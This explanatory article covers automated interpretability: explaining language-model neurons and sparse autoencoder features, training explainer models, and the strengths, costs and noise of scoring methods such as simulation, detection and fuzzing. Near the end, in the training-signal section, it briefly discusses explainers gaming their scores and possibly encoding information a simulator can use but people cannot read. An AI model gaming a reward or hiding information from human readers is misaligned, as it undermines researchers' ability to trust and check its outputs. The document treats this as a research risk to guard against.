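# Training language models to explain neurons and sparse autoencoder features

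## Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and the task of explaining them

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe the parts of a neural network in ordinary words. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. The parts are single neurons or the units of an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, and each responds to some pattern in text. A description might read "technical terms related to reinforcement learning". Researchers at first wrote these descriptions by hand, after looking through the texts on which a neuron was most active. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Since then, several groups have trained models specifically to write explanations, rather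 than only prompting a general-purpose model.

### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Submissions" may enter the model as "Sub" and "missions". For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers inside the model at any point are its activations, and the vector that runs from layer to layer is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

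$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. At any layer, then, the stream equals the representation of the input token plus everything that earlier components have written to it.

A neuron is one unit of an MLP. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes it by two vectors. The key vector $k_i$ determines when the neuron is active. The model takes the dot product of $k_i$ and the incoming vector $x$, then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get the activation $H_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$. The neuron adds its value vector $u_i$, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of $H_i u_i$ over all its neurons.

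Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of this research, has a slightly different design. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, gives the activation of the model's neuron $i$ as $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z)\,(w_i^2 \cdot z)$, where $z$ is the residual stream before the MLP and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, in which case it needs two descriptions. For example, one neuron takes its lowest values in passages about the Pacific Northwest and its highest in passages that mention the eastern Sierra or the east coast.

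### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons in language models are hard to explain because few of them stand for only one thing. For example, one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere with one another, so when one property is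 present, others appear to be slightly present too.

Elhage and colleagues' simplest case has five properties and two dimensions. When all five properties occur often, the trained network keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. The network's nonlinearity can filter out a false reading this small, but these readings can add up when properties occur together, so superposition helps only when the properties are rare.

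A neuron in such a network is one axis of the space, and it responds to the many directions that have a component along it. How far this holds in large models is less certain. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when properties don't outnumber neurons. Either way, polysemantic neurons are hard to describe, because an accurate description has to be a list, possibly a long one.

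### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to undo the mixing. Let $x$ be an activation vector, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one token. In the notation of He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, the encoder turns $x$ into a much longer vector $f$:

$$f = \sigma(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e).$$

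The decoder then rebuilds the original from $f$:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are constant offsets, all of them learned. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $f$, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

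Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one SAE unit, and it changes from token to token. The vector $v_i$, column $i$ of the matrix $W_d$, stays fixed. It is the unit's decoder direction, which the unit adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length 1. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could reduce the penalty by making all the activations smaller and the directions longer, without making the SAE any sparser. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and has the encoder keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$, setting the rest to zero.

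The resulting units are often much easier to describe than neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. But the units are imperfect detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a unit for words that start with S that can fail to activate on "short", because a more specific "short" unit has absorbed part of its direction. Describing the first unit as detecting words that start with S would then be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. They add that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their units. An explanation of an SAE unit is therefore about one learned dictionary, and only indirectly about the model.

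Neurons and SAE units each assign a number to every token, so the same methods can explain both. Both are called "features" here.

### The size of the job

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately would require 917,504 descriptions. Choi and colleagues had a human expert describe 100 neurons, which took six hours. At that pace, writing all 917,504 descriptions would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work.

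SAEs multiply the number of units to explain. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for the same model, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each, so at least eight million features. Gao and colleagues trained a single SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Not all features in a large dictionary are usable. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were ever active. Even so, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call interpretation by hand infeasible at this scale.

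Language models make it affordable to explain neurons and features. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost 1,300 dollars with the open-weight Llama 3.1, compared with about 200,000 dollars with earlier methods. Knowing whether an explanation is right is now a harder problem than producing one for a fraction of a cent.

### What an explanation has to do

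He and colleagues define the task as writing a description that captures the "semantic and structural essence" of a feature's vector. This is a fair statement of the aim, but it gives no way to test an explanation. Choi and colleagues offer a testable definition. A feature is a function that assigns a number to each token in its context, and a good explanation is a text that would let a reader who has never seen the feature predict those numbers.

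This definition involves three roles. The target model is the network that contains the feature. The explainer is the language model that writes the explanation, usually after reading texts with the most strongly activating tokens marked, though some explainers receive the feature's vector instead. The simulator takes the reader's place, using an explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of a new text. One of Choi and colleagues' training examples pairs the explanation "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the text "Submissions are due September 1st". The simulator has to output a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token, and training compares those numbers with the real activations.

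The same model can fill more than one of these roles. In OpenAI's work, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, and GPT-2 was the target. To explain neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues trained one copy of the model as a simulator and another as an explainer.

EleutherAI uses a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", to distinguish two kinds of error in explanations. The OpenAI team, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), credit their colleague Leo Gao with finding the original "don't stop" neuron and noticing that the explanations were too broad. The table applies three candidate explanations to four invented phrases.

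| Phrase | Feature on "stop" | Prediction from "the word 'stop'" | Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't'" | Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | active | active | active | active |
| They won't stop | active | active | inactive | active |
| The bus stop | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Please stop | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |

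The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case in which the feature is active, so its recall is perfect, but only half of its positive predictions are correct, so its precision is 50%. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision and 50% recall. The broad explanation's error is harder to detect, because on texts that activate the feature it does exactly as well as the correct explanation, and a score computed mostly on such texts can fail to reflect the error.

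### What activates a feature and what it causes

So far "explaining a feature" has meant describing the text that activates it. An active feature also affects what the model does next, and features that activate on the same text can have different effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model keep count of sentences. A description of its inputs would be the same in both cases.

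*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and makes words about war more likely. Taken together, the feature's inputs and its effect suggest that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would show alone. EleutherAI found a more extreme case in the small model Pythia. That feature activates on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation with no visible pattern, yet it promotes "she", "her" and "herself", so no one could have described it correctly from its inputs alone.

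One way to read a feature's effect on the model's output takes little compute. A language model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the model's usual normalisation and then $W_U$ directly to a feature's vector, and give the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. To test a description of the effect, they force the feature to a high activation while the target model continues an open prompt such as "I think". A judge model then has to distinguish the resulting texts from two other sets, made by forcing random features.

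Descriptions built from activating texts generally predicted inputs better, and those built from promoted tokens matched outputs better, often by wide margins. Combinations of the two did best overall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons as causal claims, and found little or no evidence that the neurons influenced the concepts the explanations named. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what activates a feature and still be a poor guide to changing the model's behaviour by switching that feature on.

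### Ways to train an explainer

There is no set of explanations known to be true to train on. The closest substitute is a set of reference labels, which are existing explanations, usually from Neuronpedia, an open platform for browsing SAE features. Language models wrote most of these labels. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the default labels that He and colleagues use.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce a given target text for a given input. When the targets are reference labels, the explainer learns to imitate them, including their mistakes.

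Distillation is fine-tuning a model on the outputs of another model or procedure that uses more compute, so that it learns to produce similar outputs directly.

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, so it doesn't require an ideal answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common method, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

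In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a separate procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For an explainer, the reward can come from the target model's activations, without a reference label.

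## How an explanation is scored

Preference training needs a way to rank two explanations, and reinforcement learning needs a reward, so both need a numerical score for each explanation. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such scores. They use different texts and differ greatly in how much compute they require, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### The simulation score

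OpenAI's 2023 work introduced the simulation score, and researchers still compare newer scores with it. The inputs are an explanation, a set of texts and the feature's true activation on every token of those texts. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts the activations. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

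$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts 1, 2 and 3 where the true values are 10, 20 and 30 gets a perfect score.

The choice of texts matters more than the formula. According to Paulo and colleagues, a given SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a small random sample would usually contain no activations. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a "top-and-random" mixture, which combines the texts with the strongest activations and some random ones. Most neurons still scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on this work by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons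 in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and could fail badly on texts unlike those in the sample.

### The "stop" feature on ten snippets

The feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how much a score can depend on the sample. The table lists ten invented snippets, each marked 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is inactive. It has one value per snippet instead of one per token to keep the arithmetic short.

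| Snippet | Feature | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| We don't stop for lunch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They won't stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It won't stop raining | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The bus stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Please stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bowl of soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The train was late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her second novel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest rates rose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

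With only zeros and ones, the correlation reduces to

$$r = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the snippets that an explanation correctly predicts to be active and inactive, $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ counts misses. The broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", has four true positives, two false alarms, no misses and four true negatives. Its correlation is $16/24 = 0.67$, with precision 0.67 and recall 1. The narrow explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", has two true positives, no false alarms, two misses and six true negatives. Its correlation is $12/\sqrt{384} = 0.61$, with precision 1 and recall 0.5.

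Replacing "The bus stop" and "Please stop" with two snippets about something else removes all of the broad explanation's errors, so it scores a perfect 1, the same as the correct explanation. The narrow one stays at 0.61. The broad explanation's lead over the narrow one grows from 0.06 to 0.39, even though the feature and the explanations haven't changed.

The two snippets that made the difference are hard negatives, which are texts that don't activate the feature but would if a plausible wrong explanation were true. Random sampling rarely finds them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues work this out for a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $p$ of texts contain "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$. If one text in a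 thousand contains "2001", the sample exposes the error about once in 200 scorings. The rest of the time, an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers can get a perfect score.

Hard negatives therefore require a deliberate search. EleutherAI tried using texts that activate a feature's neighbours, which are the features with the most similar decoder directions. The method did not fully account for neighbours that are active on the same text as the feature, and the group put the results in an appendix.

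### Detection, fuzzing and two cheaper scores

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute and may be unnecessary for sparse features. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of a sparse feature's variance comes from whether it is active. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating texts from the rest.

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the explanation and several whole texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI's early version used 20 random texts and 50 activating ones, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts. On the ten snippets, the broad explanation gets 0.83 and the narrow one 0.75. Without the two hard negatives, the broad one again gets 1, so detection has the same weakness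 as simulation. Detection also doesn't test whether the explanation identifies the right token.

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies which tokens activate a feature. The scorer is given texts with some tokens marked and must classify whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In wrongly marked examples, the marks are on other tokens, chosen at random. An explanation that names the right token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to use both. However, when EleutherAI checked results by hand, it found that the scorer recognised almost none of the wrongly marked examples.

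Surprisal scoring uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. For a text $x$ and an explanation $z$ it computes

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed stand-in explanation. A good explanation should make activating texts easier to predict and leave others unaffected. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. Embedding scoring uses the same statistic, but replaces the difference in log-probability with the similarity between two vectors, one for the explanation and one for the text, both from a small encoding model.

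The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring one explanation per feature on 100 texts. "All at once" simulation reads the predictions for every token from a single run of the model, which requires token probabilities that providers of closed models don't supply. "Token by token" simulation has the model write out each prediction as a number.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
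|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores agree less well with people's ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The ratings measure how well an explanation fits the texts the raters saw, so they are weak evidence about precision on other texts.

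The score also depends on which activating texts are used, because testing only on the strongest activations can hide an explanation's failures on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues tested explanations of more than 500 features, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each feature and drawing the activating texts evenly from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from only the strongest activations were better at ruling out non-activating texts, but they missed more of the weakly activating texts and were less accurate overall.

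### Scores that use newly written texts

Instead of searching for texts, a researcher can have a language model write them from the explanation. Generative accuracy, as He and colleagues use it, starts with a generator model that writes $N = 10$ sentences meant to activate the feature, knowing only the explanation. The target model then processes the sentences, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature strongly enough:

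$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\Big[\max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > T\Big].$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of sentence $s_k$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $T$ is half the highest activation recorded for the feature on Neuronpedia.

This score reverses the order of the two "stop" explanations. If the generator writes ten sentences containing "stop" and three of them say "don't stop" or "won't stop", the broad explanation scores 0.3. Every sentence written from "'stop' after 'don't'" activates the feature, so the narrow explanation scores 1, as high as the correct one. Generative accuracy resembles precision, so it does not penalise an explanation for leaving out "won't".

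An advantage of this test is that the target model's activations decide the result, so no language model has to judge it. But the generator can still fail. When EleutherAI tried an earlier form of the test on 300 explanations, the generator wrote no activating sentences for many of them, and EleutherAI could not tell whether the explanations lacked context or the generator was too weak.

The input score of Gur-Arieh and colleagues adds a comparison. From the description, a generator (they used Gemini 1.5 Pro) writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. Each sentence counts as its highest activation on any token. The description passes if the average over the first five is greater than the average over the neutral five,

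$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}},$$

and the score for a method is the percentage of its descriptions that pass.

This test is lenient. If one of five "stop" sentences contains "don't stop" and none of the neutral sentences activates the feature, both the broad and the narrow explanation pass. For neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of ordinary descriptions passed, compared with 89.8% of descriptions that Transluce had selected for their simulation scores, though the selected ones also came from a more elaborate pipeline.

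He and colleagues keep the size of the difference, which the pass mark discards. Their discriminative gap is

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}},$$

the average peak activation on texts written to activate the feature, minus the average on texts written not to. Its units are those of the activation itself, so values from different models or layers aren't comparable, and a few features with large activations can dominate an average.

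### Scores for what a feature does to the output

All of these scores concern the text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output score instead measures how well a description matches the feature's effect on what the target model writes. The model writes a set of texts with the feature forced to a high activation, and does the same for two random features. Each set has 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, from three open prompts at four steering strengths. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then uses the description to pick the feature's set out of the three. The score is the judge's success rate, which would be a third by guessing.

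For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, an open-weight Google model, the judge chose the right set for 49.2% of descriptions written from activating texts and 56.5% of those written from promoted tokens. Both rates are above chance, but many descriptions did not identify their feature's effect. The wrong sets are also easy to rule out. They come from two random features that usually have little to do with the one under test, so a vague description may be enough to choose the right set.

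Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, replaces the three-way choice with a continuous quantity. Let $g$ be a text that the target model writes normally from prompt $x$, and $i$ one that it writes while the experimenters change the feature's activation. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\,\big],$$

where $p(z \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that a scorer model assigns to the explanation $z$ after reading the text. A positive score means that the changed text makes the explanation easier to guess.

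A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a few words, which is trivially easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only at equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the average KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the next-token distributions with and without the intervention. One feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, like the Pythia feature that promotes "she" and "her", is easier to describe by its effect. It makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. Across features in that layer, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated.

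OpenAI had a causal test of its own in 2023, the ablation score. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the target model's output changes. In Atkinson and Feucht's notation it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{AvgJSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]},$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's output distribution on text $x$. In the numerator the neuron $n$ takes its simulated values $s(x)$, and in the denominator it always takes its average value $\mu$. AvgJSD is a distance between distributions, averaged over tokens. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the constant average scores 0. OpenAI found the score too expensive for routine use and relied mostly on correlation, which tracked it reasonably well. An explanation can get a high ablation score without mentioning the neuron's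 effect, because the test needs only accurate activations.

### Agreement with a reference label

The approach that needs the least compute compares the explanation with an existing label, without running the target model. An encoding model turns both texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore, an alternative, matches the two texts token by token. Both methods give repeatable scores, but they reproduce any error in the label. They are also insensitive to small differences in wording that change what an explanation predicts. For example, "'stop' after 'don't'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" share almost all their words but give different predictions for half of the activating snippets.

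*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) shows how little cosine similarities between explanations vary. When two different explainers described the same feature, the average similarity was 0.85 for one target model and 0.84 for another. For deliberate paraphrases of one explanation, it was about 0.95. The 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated explanations would be.

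He and colleagues use text similarity without labels. They take the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder directions are least alike, and measure the share of these pairs whose explanations are among the most similar 10% of all pairs. They call this share the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate. It would be 10% if the wording of explanations were unrelated to the features' directions, and higher values suggest that an explainer gives the same generic description to unrelated features. Because features with dissimilar directions can still respond to related text, the rate can help check a whole set of explanations but cannot show that any one of them is wrong.

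### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations

Problems with high-scoring explanations had already appeared in the first large machine-written set. In 2023 Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons in the set. For each neuron, they built one group of sentences to find false alarms and another to find misses. For the first group, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and removed invalid or ambiguous ones.

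Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and one described as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself". Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of them had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score could not separate good explanations from bad ones, but the audit doesn't show that the score is useless over its full range.

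Their causal test copied activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they recorded a neuron's activation while GPT-2 XL processed "The year after 2000 is", then inserted that value while it processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Groups of neurons that the researchers chose using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups on most tasks, with a small advantage for numbers. Groups that they chose directly by how well activations matched the concept did far better. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so neurons with the right effects existed, but the explanations did not identify them.

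Many explanations were also worded ambiguously. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and others had forms like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. A scorer has to guess what such wording covers.

These results concern single neurons in a 2019 model and explanations from a prompted GPT-4, so they don't measure how accurate current explainers are on SAE features. But the sampling problem affects any score that uses a few random negatives, whichever model wrote the explanation.

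### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

A score can also be wrong because it is noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much a feature's score changes when the procedure varies. They used SAEs for two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. Separate experiments compared four corpora, five random draws of texts, two explainers, four wordings of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases), and three SAE designs. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

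The explanations were scored by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation's concept. The score then measures whether the neuron or feature activates more strongly on texts that express the concept than on texts that don't.

The choice of corpus and the draw of texts mattered most. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38%, and the SAE design for 2%. The paper's running text instead gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for the design, which supports the same conclusion. For detection, the corpus was the largest source, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. The SAE design accounted for 15% for detection on Apertus and no more than 3% anywhere else. The shares of the five sources add up to about 100%, so they measure the sources relative to one another, not the size of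 the noise relative to real differences between features.

The intraclass correlation does. It is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference. Each cell lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

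| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

After a new draw of texts, the top ten features by simulation, detection or purity score overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. One Pythia feature received nearly identical explanations in all five draws (average cosine similarity 0.96) and had a detection score of 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

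Some of this instability probably comes from the set-up. The simulation prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per text, whereas the original method predicts a number for every token. In the draw experiment, the texts came from each feature's 100 strongest texts. If most of the numbers to predict are high, a correlation over a few of them will be unstable. The average simulation score over about 240 Pythia features also moved from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Independent sampling errors would almost cancel in an average over that many features, so something common to all the features in a draw must have contributed.

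Fuzzing scores averaged about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, which leaves few real differences between features to measure. This may be why fuzzing did so much worse here than in Paulo and colleagues' comparison with human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues limit their conclusions to the scorer, layers and SAEs they tested, but a single score from a single draw is still weak evidence that one feature is easier to explain than another.

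### From score to training signal

Training uses a score far more often than evaluation does. With six candidate explanations for each of 10,000 features, each round requires 60,000 scorings. At the Llama prices above, that costs about $350 with detection, $2,200 with simulation all at once and $11,200 with simulation token by token, although a small simulator fine-tuned for the task can reduce the cost of simulation. Work that doesn't depend on the explanation is done only once per feature. For the output score, this includes generating all the steered texts, so each additional candidate requires only one more call to the judge. Generative accuracy requires new sentences and a new run of the target model for every candidate.

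Noise affects preference training differently from evaluation. An evaluator compares features, whereas preference training compares explanations of one feature and can score them all on the same texts, so an unlucky draw of texts affects every candidate. The paraphrase row of the table comes closest to this situation. In that row, simulation and detection are fairly reliable but fuzzing is not, so an explainer trained on fuzzing scores could be rewarded for wording that doesn't change the meaning. Using the same texts also means that the winner may be the explanation that happens to suit them. Averaging over several draws reduces this risk, but four draws require four times as much scoring and only halve the random error.

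A score also has to remain reliable when an explainer is optimised against it, because training favours any explanation that scores well, even for the wrong reason. With random negatives, simulation and detection would push an explainer towards "the word 'stop'". Generative accuracy would push it towards the narrowest phrase that reliably activates the feature. He et al. saw signs of this when they picked the best of several candidates by activation. As they raised the number of candidates from two to six to ten, generative accuracy increased and the output score fell, which they attribute to a narrowing of meaning.

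Atkinson and Feucht describe a less obvious risk, that an explanation could contain information that a simulator can use but a person cannot read. OpenAI checked that people preferred explanations with higher scores, but its explainer was a prompted GPT-4 not trained on the score. Anyone who trains an explainer on the score would need to repeat the check. The same risk applies to reconstruction error, which measures how well a second model can rebuild an activation from its explanation, because both models can learn during training.

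Hard negatives lower the scores of overly broad explanations, and activating texts from the whole range of activations lower the scores of overly narrow ones. Neither corrects for quirks of the scorer, so a fair evaluation also needs a score, and preferably a scoring model, that was not used in training.

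## Open-loop and closed-loop explanation

A procedure can score an explanation as its last step, or it can use the score to influence what the explainer writes next. OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 mostly used scoring as the last step, and many of the explanations now available for SAE features come from similarly designed procedures.

### OpenAI's fixed pipeline

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran OpenAI's code and report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, the pipeline selects the five excerpts with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht instead report a sample of 50,000 texts, with the top 20 selected for each neuron.

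GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator and predicted activations from the explanation to produce the simulation score. OpenAI stored the explanation and its score in a public dataset, and the pipeline went on to the next neuron.

Listing tokens with their activations takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues found that the average explanation prompt was 2,338 tokens long, including a few worked examples. At that length, the prompts for all 307,200 neurons total about 720 million tokens, before any scoring.

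The vast majority of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger target models. More capable explainers wrote higher-scoring explanations, but people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

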